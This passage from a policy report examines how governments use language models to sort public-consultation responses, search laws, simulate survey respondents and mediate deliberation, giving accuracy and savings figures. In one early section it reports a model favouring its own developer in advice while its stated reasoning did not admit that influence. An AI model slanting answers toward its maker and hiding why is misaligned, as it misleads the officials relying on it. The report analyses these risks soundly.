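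So far, the events of 2026 suggest the opposite. The US government banned Anthropic from its agencies and later restricted the company's best models, although many agencies used its tools. But this is weak evidence, because the orders came from the president, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department, not from a regulator that relied on Claude to write rules. Several agencies also had alternatives or had barely started using Claude. In October, HHS announced that it intended to buy Claude without a competition, according to The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026). The department may simply prefer Claude, but the purchase would make another ban harder for it to cope with.

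Suppliers can also depend on the government. Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology said the February ban would discourage companies from speaking frankly with the government about appropriate uses of their technology. Regulators need that frankness because developers are often the first to learn what a new model can do.

### The reply from precedent, and the safeguards

People often reply that regulators have always relied on industry expertise. The FDA judges new drugs largely on trials that manufacturers run, and agencies often hire from the companies they oversee. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, went further and said nobody in government could get AI right. In a 2023 paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Sitaraman and Eyre answer that the government has capable specialists, but far too few.

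The reply has some merit, because the favouritism Finke and Casper measured in most models is slight, and surely smaller than a company lobbyist's. But officials know who wrote a company's submission and can allow for its bias. A summary from a rented model goes into the file as the agency's own work, and the same bias can recur in every office that uses the model.

Using several suppliers is the safeguard best supported by evidence from 2026, at least against a sudden loss of access. It protects less against errors that the suppliers' models share. To limit bias, an agency could avoid using a company's model on questions about that company and instead compare answers from two of its rivals' models.

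In-house staff could run those comparisons and keep an open-weight model ready as a backup. Sitaraman and Eyre proposed a federal AI service modelled on the US Digital Service, which had 215 employees in January 2022 and could quickly hire technologists for terms of up to four years. In 2025, the Trump administration turned the Digital Service into the home of its cost-cutting programme, DOGE, so a new AI service would need to be based elsewhere.

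Agencies could also publish their prompts and logs. Nobody can detect a slant like the one in the job advice from a single answer. Betley and colleagues found it only by changing the company names and repeating the question many times. Outsiders could run the same test on an agency's work if they had the exact prompt, the model version and the documents it used. The model's own account of its reasoning is a poor substitute, because Claude's accounts often didn't acknowledge that the company's name had affected the answer. Agencies would still have to withhold trade secrets. Once a supplier retires a model, nobody outside the company can repeat the test. If the model is open-weight, the agency could keep a copy for that purpose.

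## Analysing law, evidence and public comments with AI

The UK government runs 500 to 600 public consultations a year, and some draw more than 100,000 responses. Officials or contractors usually read a sample of the responses, list the themes, and then record which themes every response mentions. The Incubator for AI, a government team, built a tool called Consult that uses language models to do much of this work.

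The Scottish Government was the first to use Consult on a live consultation, in early 2025, when it asked how to regulate cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. It heard from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations, according to its *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*.

### How a model sorts responses

*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes how the process worked. The software first looked for patterns across all the responses to each question, produced a long list of themes and condensed it. Scottish policy officials revised the shorter list over several rounds by merging, splitting, renaming and adding themes. For example, they split a theme about all legally protected characteristics into one for each characteristic. A language model then labelled each response with the themes it contained. Because this was the first live use,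 six officials checked every response and corrected the labels.

Makinson and colleagues used an F1 score to measure how well the original labels matched the corrected ones. The score combines precision (*P*), the share of the tool's labels that the reviewer accepts, and recall (*R*), the share of the reviewer's labels that the tool finds. F1 is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), so a tool can't score well by applying every label or by applying only the obvious ones. If a reviewer labels a response "cost" and "safety" and the tool labels it only "safety", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. Evaluators then average the score over all responses.

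Consult scored 0.76 in Scotland, and officials left its labels unchanged for 60% of responses. It missed labels more often than it applied wrong ones, so officials added labels 1,671 times and removed them 763 times. It also did poorly on ideas outside its list, marking only 47 responses as containing some other theme, compared with 793 marked by officials. The officials later found that most of these ideas had been in the original long list, so changing it less might have worked better. They also found revising the themes exhausting, and Makinson and colleagues concluded that this step would not work at a larger scale.

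These errors moved the average theme about one place in the ranking, which Makinson and colleagues call negligible. That is a little generous, because in four of the six questions one theme moved four or five places.

### Agreement with people

The largest test used a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on disability benefits. For the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 reviewers checked 87,738 responses to 17 questions. They left Consult's labels unchanged for 73% of responses, and its F1 score was 0.816. When two reviewers checked the same responses separately, their labels matched exactly on 65%, with an F1 score of 0.710. The Incubator concluded that reviewers agreed with Consult more than with each other. It also found that Consult was almost equally accurate for respondents with and without a disability.

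The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. Both reviewers started from Consult's labels and changed the ones they disagreed with. If one reviewer adds a label and the other removes a different one, each ends up closer to Consult than to the other, regardless of the labels' quality. The two scores also came from separate rounds of checking, and policy staff gave more feedback on the themes between those rounds.

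The Incubator ran the same two rounds on responses sent through a campaign website. In the first round, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against two reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In the second, it scored 0.86 against one reviewer. The Incubator found this encouraging, but the two rounds are probably not comparable, because the score almost doubled between them.

Britain's Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute built a Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) on Google's Gemini models. In the department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), people labelled 9,098 responses without seeing the tool's answers, and the tool scored 0.75. On live consultations, where researchers corrected the tool's labels on 720 responses, it scored 0.93. Part of the gap probably comes from anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to an answer they have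 already seen, which the first test avoided. But the two tests used different consultations, and crowdsourced workers helped to label most of the responses in the first. On the three questions that the department's own researchers had labelled, the blind scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.90.

In the blind test, the tool found 124 of the 165 themes that people had identified. Half of the tool's own themes matched none of theirs, though some of these may have been real ideas that people had overlooked. The department therefore has people read a random sample of responses and revise the themes before the tool labels anything.

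The department had hoped to use the model's probabilities to flag doubtful labels. The model assigned near-certain probabilities to every label the team tested, including ones that reviewers considered wrong. An agency therefore can't rely on these probabilities to choose which responses need a human check, and has to check a random sample instead.

### Hours saved and hours promised

Published claims about time saved range from measurements of timed work to forecasts. The table includes figures from three UK government pages: *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*, *Innovation and prototyping* and *Government-built "Humphrey" AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*.

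| Figure | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 23 seconds (Scotland) and 19 seconds (benefits) to check a response | Measured | Makinson and colleagues; Incubator for AI |
| 2 hours and £240 to sort over 50,000 responses to the Independent Water Commission, plus 22 hours of checking | Measured | UK government |
| 15,000 hours and £0.5 million saved by CAT on 200,000 responses | Estimated | Department for Transport |
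| Tens of thousands of hours and millions of pounds saved by Consult in 38 consultations | Claimed without a breakdown | UK government |
| 75,000 days and £20 million a year across government | Promised | UK government |

At 20 seconds per response, the Water Commission's experts could have checked only about 4,000 responses in 22 hours, or 8% of the total. The Independent Water Commission's *Interim summary of responses* confirms that reviewers tested the tool on a sample. The team also read responses from stakeholders in detail, which presumably took more time. The government reported that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. That comparison favours Consult because a match with either group counted as agreement.

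The Department for Transport's estimate works out at four and a half minutes saved per response. It assumes that people would otherwise have analysed every response thoroughly, but officials sometimes analyse only a sample of a large consultation, and in those cases the benefit is partly that the analysis is more complete. The department rolled the tool out in April 2026, and *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload* (Horton, 2026) reported that processing times had fallen from months to hours. Reviewing the themes still takes one to five hours for every 100 responses that people read.

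*Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, an archived official page, gives £20 million as the estimated cost of the whole process, which is also the promised saving. Consult would have to do all the work to save that much, but the government says officials will always review the themes. DSIT's *Consult*, the official record of how the tool works, describes the tool's output as only an initial indication of the themes.

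A rough calculation can also test the claim for the 38 consultations. If analysing 500 consultations costs £20 million and takes 75,000 days, the average is £40,000 and 150 days. Analysing 38 average consultations by hand would cost about £1.5 million and take around 40,000 hours. Departments could have saved millions only if they used Consult on unusually large consultations, which they may well have done.

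Faster sorting would also shorten only one stage of rulemaking. In the hypothetical 36-month US rule discussed earlier, an agency spends six months answering comments and writing the final version. If sorting takes two of those months and a tool does it in a day, the agency finishes the rule about 6% sooner.

### The comment an agency can't miss

An average score is useful to a government that wants to know which themes came up most, but US agencies must respond to every significant comment, and a court can strike down a rule if they ignore one. If a rule attracts 20 significant points and a tool has a 95% chance of catching each, it has a 36% chance of catching all 20. With a 99% chance for each, it would still miss at least one about 18% of the time. CAT tries to reduce this risk by searching separately for rare themes that may matter to policy.

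US agencies have sorted public comments for decades. Cary Coglianese, a scholar of regulation, told a panel covered by Government Executive that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces into categories. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now uses AI to classify each commenter as supporting, opposing or neutral on a proposal, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. These labels help officials count comments but not identify which arguments need an answer.

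*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) argues that agencies should not use a model where checking its work takes as much effort as doing the work. Ascher is unsure whether comment summaries pass that test. An agency could find out by running the model on an old rulemaking and comparing the result with its original analysis. It could also have staff independently pick out significant comments and check whether the summary includes them.

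Officials could also use these tools to leave out comments they don't want to hear. In 2025, DOGE staff asked ChatGPT to judge, in fewer than 120 characters, whether humanities grants involved diversity programmes. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warned that officials could just as easily delete every comment that mentions race or gender. A post on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, argues more broadly that agencies using AI might meet the law's formal requirements for public comment and still defeat their purpose.

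### Searching laws and summarising evidence

According to Ascher, the US Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents. He also cites DOGE's 2025 proposal to use a language model to rescind half of all federal regulations. Setting such a target before anyone has reviewed the rules gives staff a reason to accept whatever the model flags. Ascher says proposals to automate most of a rulemaking task deserve extreme scepticism.

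A search tool of this kind would typically split the law into sections, retrieve those on the same subject, and ask a model whether they conflict or refer to something that no longer exists. A lawyer would then check the sections it flagged. Suppose an agency's regulations have 10,000 sections, of which 100 conflict with a statute. A tool that catches 95% of the conflicts and wrongly flags 5% of the other sections would find 95 real conflicts and raise 495 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in six would be right. Checking 590 sections is far less work than reading 10,000, but the tool would miss five conflicts.

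Ascher points out that a lawyer can check whether a rule fits a particular court decision, but would struggle to check a claim that it fits all the relevant ones. An AI search is therefore easier to trust when it reports a specific conflict than when it reports none. The search can settle whether a rule is outdated only when the problem is factual, such as a reference to an abolished office. Otherwise the answer depends on what the government wants the rule to achieve.

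The Incubator for AI has built tools for other documents. Extract digitises planning records, and in early tests it took under a minute to do work that took one to two hours by hand. The government made it available to every local authority in England in May 2026. Teams have also piloted Parlex, which helps officials analyse parliamentary debates and questions. The government hopes Parlex will save thousands of hours, but this has not yet been shown.

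*Governing at the Speed of Change* (2025), by the policy research organisation RAND, proposes connecting tools for analysing evidence so that officials can keep revising policy as conditions change, an approach it calls AI-enabled adaptive governance. In its example, an imaginary county is deciding where to build low-income housing. AI compares the county's housing, health and environmental plans with data on local needs, then ranks possible sites by forecasts of climate risk and population. Residents read a summary and object that it overlooks the area's many domestic workers. AI then revises the estimates and suggests changes to the budget, and an official makes the decision.

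The county is hypothetical, so the proposal has no measured savings. Joie Acosta and Sara Hughes, who wrote it for RAND, want people to fact-check what AI produces. They suggest a new oversight office to do this. Connecting the tools makes checking more important, because a wrong estimate of housing need would carry through to the site rankings and the budget.

An agency could test a tool that summarises evidence by giving it a question experts have already reviewed, then counting how many of the important studies it finds and how many citations it makes up. Officials should also ask the tool for the best arguments against a proposal, since Ascher warns that models tend to produce answers users want to hear. For an impact assessment, the agency could compare the model's forecasts for past cases with what happened, but it would need cases that were not in the training data.

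### When comments become cheap

In RAND's example, residents with local knowledge pointed out the system's mistake. Public comment exists partly to reach people like them, but AI may make them harder to find.

In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, the economist James Broughel (2026) says that writing a detailed comment on a proposed US rule used to take expertise and often a lawyer's time. Someone who filed one therefore probably had something at stake and something worth saying. If AI can write an expert-sounding comment for almost nothing, an agency can no longer tell much about the sender from how polished the comment is.

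Broughel compares this to George Akerlof's market for used cars, where sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't. Buyers offer a price for an average car, owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, and the cars left on sale get worse. With public comments, the agency is the buyer, and it offers attention instead of money. Suppose 100 people know something useful about a rule and 900 others would like to influence it. When comments take a lot of work to write, all 100 might file along with 50 of the others, and two-thirds of the comments deserve careful reading. When comments take almost no work, everybody files and the share drops to a tenth. Officials start to skim, and an informed person has less reason to spend weeks collecting data.

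Two things weaken the comparison. First, a polished comment was always partly a sign that its author had money, and Broughel notes that the largest regulated firms have long dominated the process. With AI, a nurse who knows a hospital's problems but can't afford a lawyer can now write a clear comment. Second, officials can check parts of a comment, such as a cost figure or a test result, more easily than a buyer can inspect an engine, so evidence that is hard to collect should keep its value as long as officials have time to check it.

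Comment floods began before language models. Noveck (2020) told Congress that online filing had allowed masses of duplicate and fake comments, which she called "notice-and-spam". The New York Attorney General concluded that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on the Federal Communications Commission's 2017 repeal of net neutrality were fabricated. Agencies can group identical letters fairly easily, but AI can word every copy differently. ACUS's *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021) already warned that agencies could find it hard to distinguish computer-generated comments from ones written by people.

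The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* ran every comment from two recent FCC proceedings through an AI detector and found very few that AI had written. But one of the proceedings, about the move away from traditional telephone networks, had only 61 comments, so the result is weak evidence about what would happen with a rule that millions of people care about. The institute discloses that Claude wrote the post.

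A flood of comments could distort tools that rank themes by how often they appear. On one question in the Scottish consultation, Consult counted 318 responses for the top theme and 277 for the next. Another 42 comments on the second theme would have reversed the order, and the officials' corrections did reverse it.

Fake comments do less damage where officials weigh arguments rather than count comments. *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking* argues that people are too quick to equate fake comments with election interference or identity theft. A US rulemaking isn't a vote, so a million copies of an argument count as one argument. But officials still have to find the other arguments among the copies.

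### Identity checks and other remedies

An agency could ask commenters to confirm an email address or log in with a verified identity. This would make it harder to file millions of comments under false names, but it wouldn't restore the signal Broughel describes, because a verified person can submit an AI-written comment on a subject they know nothing about. Verification could also discourage employees from criticising their employer's practices. Agencies that collect these details should explain clearly how they use and publish them, as the Government Accountability Office's *Selected Agencies Should Clearly Communicate Practices Associated with Identity Information* urges.

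Banning AI-written comments would be a poor substitute. It would depend on detectors that make mistakes, and it would exclude people who use AI because they struggle to write in English. A filing fee would restore a barrier to commenting, but it would favour wealthier commenters over more knowledgeable ones.

Agencies can do more by changing how they read comments. They can group comments that make the same argument, however it is worded, and report organised campaigns separately, as the Incubator did with the benefits campaign. They can also ask for evidence that is hard to fake and send some commenters follow-up questions. Someone who runs an affected business should be able to answer them. This takes staff time, but it is a good use of some of the hours that sorting tools save.

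If an agency wants to know how many people support a rule, it should survey a random sample of the public, because even honest comments come only from people who chose to write. In the United States, that survey would normally need clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act first. The delay helps explain the appeal of simulated respondents, which are language models prompted to answer as members of the public would.

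## Simulating the public and stakeholders with language models

To simulate a survey respondent, a researcher gives a language model a description of a person and asks it to answer a question as that person would. Repeating this with thousands of descriptions gives results that look like those of an opinion poll, almost immediately and without contacting anyone. A ministry deciding whether AI-generated images should carry labels could try five versions of the rule on a simulated public in an afternoon and see which groups seemed likely to object.

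The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *AI use needs a cautionary pause* says the main attraction of simulation for policymakers is testing new policy ideas and the public's possible reaction to them. Companies already sell such forecasts. *Permission to go*, Government Transformation's profile of Electric Twin founder Ben Warner, says the company's models are 96% accurate and answer 100,000 times faster than a survey. The 96% figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because on many questions a person who always guessed the most common answer would be right more than half the time.

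### From short biographies to two-hour interviews

The method predates ChatGPT. In *Out of One, Many* (2022), Argyle, Busby and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3 short first-person biographies based on real participants in US election surveys, with details such as race, age, party and church attendance. They measured how likely the model was to complete a sentence about the person's vote with each candidate's name.

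Text on the internet doesn't represent the population, so simply asking a model how Americans will vote could give a skewed answer. Argyle and colleagues took the mix of biographies from a representative survey instead. For each type of person *b*, they needed two numbers, and they added up the products:

predicted support = sum over *b* of (share of *b* in the population) × (probability of support that the model gives for *b*)

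The survey supplies the first number. The forecast is only as good as the model's estimate of the second.

GPT-3 put Donald Trump's share of the two-party vote in 2016 at 43.2%, compared with 47.7% among the survey's participants. For 2020, which came after the model's training data ended, its estimate was 47.2%, compared with 41.2% in the survey. It matched the individual votes of strong partisans 97% of the time, as expected, since the biography it was given stated their party. Among independents who leaned towards neither party, it was right only 53% of the time in 2020, barely better than chance. Officials learn most from surveying people whose views don't follow from their party. Argyle and colleagues suggested using the method to try out questions and hypotheses before paying for human respondents.

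Later research found more problems, and *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) recounts two of the main results. Bisbee and colleagues showed that simulated answers can misrepresent how much opinion varies in a population and its subgroups. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that a model's answers shift with the order and labels of the options, so apparent support for a policy can change for reasons unrelated to it.

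A team led by Joon Sung Park tried to fix this by giving the model much more information about each person. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions, and a model then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, on their behalf. The early result became famous as "85% accuracy", and the Lee Kuan Yew School reported it that way. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) correctly explains that the simulations were 85% as accurate as the participants were when they answered the same questions again two weeks later. People repeat only about 80% of their answers, so the simulations matched roughly two answers in three.

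*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the revised version of the study. It uses Claude Opus 5.5 and adds the baselines a buyer would need.

| Method | Survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 35% |
| Always choosing the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Model given demographic facts | 60.4% |
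| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The cheapest simulations, which need only demographic facts, were about one point more accurate than giving everybody the same answer. The detailed simulations were much more accurate, but Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. An agency might be able to use shorter interviews, because accuracy fell only to 67.1% when the researchers randomly deleted 80% of the transcript. It could also reuse the interviews for many later questions, but it would have to contact people before making its first forecast.

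### Where the simulated public differs from the real one

In 2026, the Pew Research Center ran one of the most demanding tests, building a "digital twin" for each panel member who had answered one of three surveys between January and April (*Methodology*, 2026). Each twin had a demographic profile, the person's answers to 71 questions from an earlier survey, and notes on the person that GPT-5.1 had written in the role of a social scientist. Each twin then answered the new survey one question at a time, with the questions and options in the order its human counterpart had seen.

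Pew gave the January survey to twins of 6,700 people, using two models. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) reports an average error of 11.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 13.3 for GPT-5.1. A perfectly random sample of about 12 people would be off by 11.4 points on average if opinion were evenly split. Real polls don't have perfectly random samples either, but they usually miss by less. Both models are now several versions old, and Pew notes that newer ones could have smaller errors.

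The table has examples from Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (2026), *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) and *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026).

| Answer | US adults | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Approve of President Trump's performance (April) | 34% | 46% |
| China benefits more than the US from trade between them | 42% | 98% |
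| India has been getting stronger | 30% | 88% |
| The First Amendment guarantees freedom of the press | 52% | 98% |
| "Stands up for what he believes in" describes Trump very well | 38% | 39% |

Even the close match in the last row is misleading. All the other simulated respondents said the phrase described Trump fairly well, while 35% of real adults said it described him not too well or not at all well. Simulated respondents also chose "not sure" only 4% of the time when it was available, compared with 16% for real people. "Not sure" may be the most important answer when the question is about a proposed AI rule that few people have heard of.

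*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) offers a partial explanation for this uniformity. When researchers asked a model the same question 200 times, it gave the same answer every time. When they asked it once how the answers would divide, it correctly estimated a 70/30 split. A pollster who asks a thousand simulated people one by one may therefore get a worse result than one who asks the model for the percentages. Pew's researchers knew that such overall estimates tend to be more accurate, but wanted individual answers so they could see which groups the model got wrong and break down the results as in a normal survey.

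*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports smaller errors when comparing whole distributions of answers. Its measure, total variation distance, is the share of respondents who would have to change their answer for the simulated and real distributions to match. On questions it had not seen, from surveys similar to those in its training, the researchers' model had an error of about 4.5%, compared with 5.1% for a statistical model using only demographics and 5.6% for the national figure. Its advantage was therefore about one respondent in a hundred. On a separate set of new questions, Claude Opus 5.5, given a few examples, had an error of 3.3%, compared with 4.7% for the researchers' model.

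An agency can't easily tell in advance which model to trust. In Pew's January survey, 69% of adults were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country. Claude's simulated public was 70% dissatisfied and GPT-5.1's was 100%. But on the statement that most big issues have clear solutions, GPT-5.1's figure of 57% was almost exactly right, and Claude's was about 30 points too low. Someone who wanted a particular answer could try several models and report the most convenient result. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines this risk by varying the model, its settings, the amount of demographic detail and the presentation of the answer scale. To guard against it, an agency could fix these choices before running the simulation and publish every version it ran.

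### Minorities, new questions and changes of mind

Officials often want a simulation when they know little about how a group will react, and simulations often do worst in those cases. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that Pew's synthetic surveys were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. In April, 88% of simulated Republicans approved of Trump, compared with 69% of real ones.

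More detail about individuals doesn't reliably solve this. In Park and colleagues' study, the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups was 7.9 points when the model had only demographic facts and 5.2 points when it had both interviews and survey answers. But with interviews alone, the gap between racial groups grew from 1.8 to 3.6 points. These gaps are modest, and the study covered only interviews in English in the United States.

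Results from other countries vary more. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that, on a European survey, simulated and real national averages had a median correlation of −0.03, so the simulation was useless for telling countries apart. Naming the country in the prompt raised the correlation to 0.52. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to simulate a less-studied national population, and found that the results of two methods both diverged meaningfully from human samples.

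Simulations can also miss the differences between people in the same group. Park and colleagues measured how closely each person's attitudes followed their general ideology. The average correlation was 0.26 for real people, 0.57 for simulations based on demographics, and 0.38 for the best-informed simulations. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) found the same pattern in three US political surveys, where simulated publics were more polarised than real ones and had less variety within each party. Adding random noise to the answers didn't help. A minister relying on such a simulation might give up on a compromise that many voters in both parties would accept.

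New policies are a harder test for a simulation than old survey questions, because the training data may contain other polls on an old question. Trump's approval rating fell from 37% in January 2026 to 34% in April, but Pew's simulation put it at 46% both times, a level his actual rating had last reached in February 2025. A simulation that relies on old opinion could fail to show a backlash while it is happening.

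Elections are a cleaner test because nobody knows the result beforehand. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared forecasts for 14 Senate races. Synthetic data missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points and polling averages by 6.4 (root-mean-square errors, which give more weight to large misses). The difference was smaller than Pew's findings might suggest, and neither method was very accurate. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it had an interest in synthetic data doing worse, and 14 races are a small sample.

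A ministry may care less about present opinion than about how much a policy or message would change it. Park and colleagues reran five published experiments on both their participants and the simulations. The demographic simulations overstated the effects by a median factor of 8.2, and the best-informed simulations by 4.9. One experiment had no detectable effect on people but a statistically significant effect in the demographic simulation. But the simulations ranked the five effects in roughly the right order, so they might help staff choose which messages to test on people first, though five experiments are too few to rely on.

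### Who uses simulated respondents

Few government uses are documented. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* describes digital twins of public opinion as emerging, and mostly discusses what could happen once agencies adopt them. Public documents may also miss some uses, because an agency could run a simulation informally while drafting a rule and never record it.

Commercial and political users are easier to find. New Statesman (2026) calls simulated respondents perhaps the most controversial AI technique in modern polling. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviewed Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab about when political parties can use simulated focus groups. Academic research has come closer to AI policy. *Conditional Endorsement* used data from the OECD's survey of adult skills to simulate how people with different skills would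 judge Canada's national AI strategy.

Vendors have some favourable evidence. Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study* describes a comparison of Electric Twin's simulated respondents with human panels on subjects including personal finances, shopping and British support for Ukraine. Michael Muthukrishna, a professor at the London School of Economics, said the simulated answers fell within the range of real people's answers on most of the questions. That may be good enough for market research, but if human panels disagree with each other, a simulation can fall within their range and still be several points from the truth. Familiar subjects such as shopping are also probably easier to simulate than a rule nobody has seen before.

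### Correcting the forecast with real answers

Asking more simulated people doesn't remove a model's errors. A poll of 10,000 simulated respondents appears to have a margin of error of about one point, even if the model is wrong by 12 points. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) therefore proposes limiting how many simulated answers analysts count, based on how far the model's past answers have differed from real people's. Analysts can read the limit as the number of human respondents the model is worth.

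Another approach is to survey a smaller number of real people and use them to correct the simulation. Statisticians call a recent version of this prediction-powered inference. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) traces its logic to older survey methods that combined a human sample with predictions from a model. In its simplest form:

corrected estimate = simulated mean + average gap between real and simulated answers for the same people

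Suppose 62% of 10,000 simulated respondents support a rule. The agency then asks 500 randomly chosen real people, and 51% support it. The simulation had predicted 60% support among those same 500 people, which was 9 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 9, or 53%.

The result is two points higher than the 51% in the real survey because the simulation rated the 500 people slightly less supportive than the whole population (60% compared with 62%). The correction treats this as a sign that the real sample happened to include too few supporters. How much weight that sign deserves depends on how well the simulation tells one person from another. A more general formula makes the weight, *w*, explicit:

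corrected estimate = real mean + *w* × (simulated mean for everyone − simulated mean for the people surveyed)

With *w* = 1, this gives 53% again. If the real and simulated answers have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the best weight is about 0.5 and the estimate is 52%. A weight of 1 would then make the estimate no more precise than the real survey alone, because noise in the simulated answers would cancel the benefit.

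With the best weight and a very large simulated sample, *n* real answers give about the same precision as *n* / (1 − *ρ*²) real answers would alone, where *ρ* is the correlation between real and simulated answers. For 500 real answers and a correlation of 0.5, that is 500 / 0.75, or about 667. With only 10,000 simulated respondents, it is about 656. The margin of error falls from about 4.4 percentage points to 3.8. At a correlation of 0.3, the 500 answers would be equivalent to only 549, and at 0.9 to more than 2,600.

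The real sample has to represent the population, since a correction based on volunteers would bring in the volunteers' bias. It also has to include enough people from every group that matters. If 60 of 500 respondents belong to a minority, the margin of error for that minority is about 13 points, and a correlation of 0.5 between simulated and real answers within the group only reduces it to 11. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) concludes that no single minimum number of real answers works everywhere, because the minimum depends on the response rate, the subgroup and how much opinion varies, among other things.

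Surveying real people also loses much of the time that simulation saves. A US federal agency would normally wait months for Paperwork Reduction Act clearance before surveying those 500 people. It could use the simulation during that wait to find confusing questions. *Rectification Difficulty* suggests predicting from past surveys which questions the model will probably get wrong, then putting those questions to more real people. This requires no pilot survey on the new questions.

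### What a forecast can't replace

Even a perfect forecast of opinion would miss most of what officials can learn from a consultation. Suppose a regulator proposes that hospitals report serious AI errors within 24 hours. A simulation might correctly predict that 70% of hospital managers would support this. A real manager might reply that the supplier takes three days to release the logs, and suggest that the rule cover suppliers too. The manager knows something that isn't in the training data, and can reject the question instead of choosing one of the answers offered. Other participants might then change their minds, or accept the rule in exchange for a longer deadline.

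Staff can try to anticipate such replies by asking a model to play a hospital, a trade union or an AI company and attack a draft. This could be a useful rehearsal, because staff lose little more than the time it takes to dismiss a wrong objection. An agency could test the method on a past rule that the model has not seen, by counting how many significant points from the real comments the model also raised. But a simulated company can't reveal a real company's private costs, and its agreement to a compromise doesn't bind anyone.

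Simulations are particularly weak at bargaining. Park and colleagues had their participants play five economic games for real money, in which players decide how much to share with or trust each other. No simulation predicted people's choices more closely than guessing the average choice, and adding information from interviews didn't help. The models' choices were closer than people's to those that would earn the most money. Negotiations over a regulation are more complicated than these games, so there is little reason to expect simulations of them to be more accurate.

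eWEEK warns that synthetic consultation could gradually crowd out slower and messier public engagement. It also argues that legitimacy often comes from giving a voice to the people a policy affects most, whom a statistically representative sample may barely include. An agency can reduce this risk by labelling a simulation as a forecast and keeping it out of the count of people it has consulted.

### AI as a mediator between real people

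AI can also help real participants reach agreement. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues described in 2024. Participants write their opinions on a question. One language model drafts several statements that the group might support, and a second model predicts how much each participant would endorse them. The participants rank the drafts and criticise the top-ranked one, and the system then writes a revised version.

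The second model is a kind of simulated respondent, but its mistakes matter less here. If it wrongly predicts that someone will like a statement, that person can rank the statement last and explain why.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. That is a modest majority, but an AI mediator that was only as good as a person could still be useful, because it can serve many groups at once. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that groups were less divided after mediation and that statements won more approval after a round of criticism. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave minorities more weight. Tessler and colleagues repeated the experiment with a representative sample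 of the UK and again found that groups moved closer together on some topics.

But a less divided group has not necessarily made a better decision, since it could agree on a vague or wrong statement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation* cites Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández adds that choosing what the system optimises already involves a view about what deliberation is for. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the participants never interact directly. They can't question each other or strike a deal, so the process lacks some of what makes a face-to-face citizens' assembly valuable.

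A regulator could still use such a system to find out whether nurses, patients and software companies can agree on a reporting rule. Unlike a simulation, it would let the nurses themselves say that the draft had failed to address their concerns. Other tools are better at showing where people disagree. Pol.is, for example, collects votes on short statements and groups participants with similar views, without producing one agreed text.

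AI mediation saves the mediator's time but not the participants', who still have to read the statements, write criticisms and come back for the next round. *Habermolt* (2026) tries to save their time too by letting them delegate the discussion to AI representatives. This brings back the problem of predicting what a person thinks. Even Park and colleagues' best-informed frontier simulations, which drew on a two-hour interview and survey answers, got more than a quarter of their subjects' answers wrong. People who wanted to be sure that their representative had spoken for them would have to check what it had said, which would take up some of the time they had saved.

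## Drafting rules and laws with AI

Only the regulatory text of a US rule, which goes into the Code of Federal Regulations, is legally binding. The preamble, which explains the agency's reasons, is usually much longer, and a language model can produce something that looks like one in minutes.

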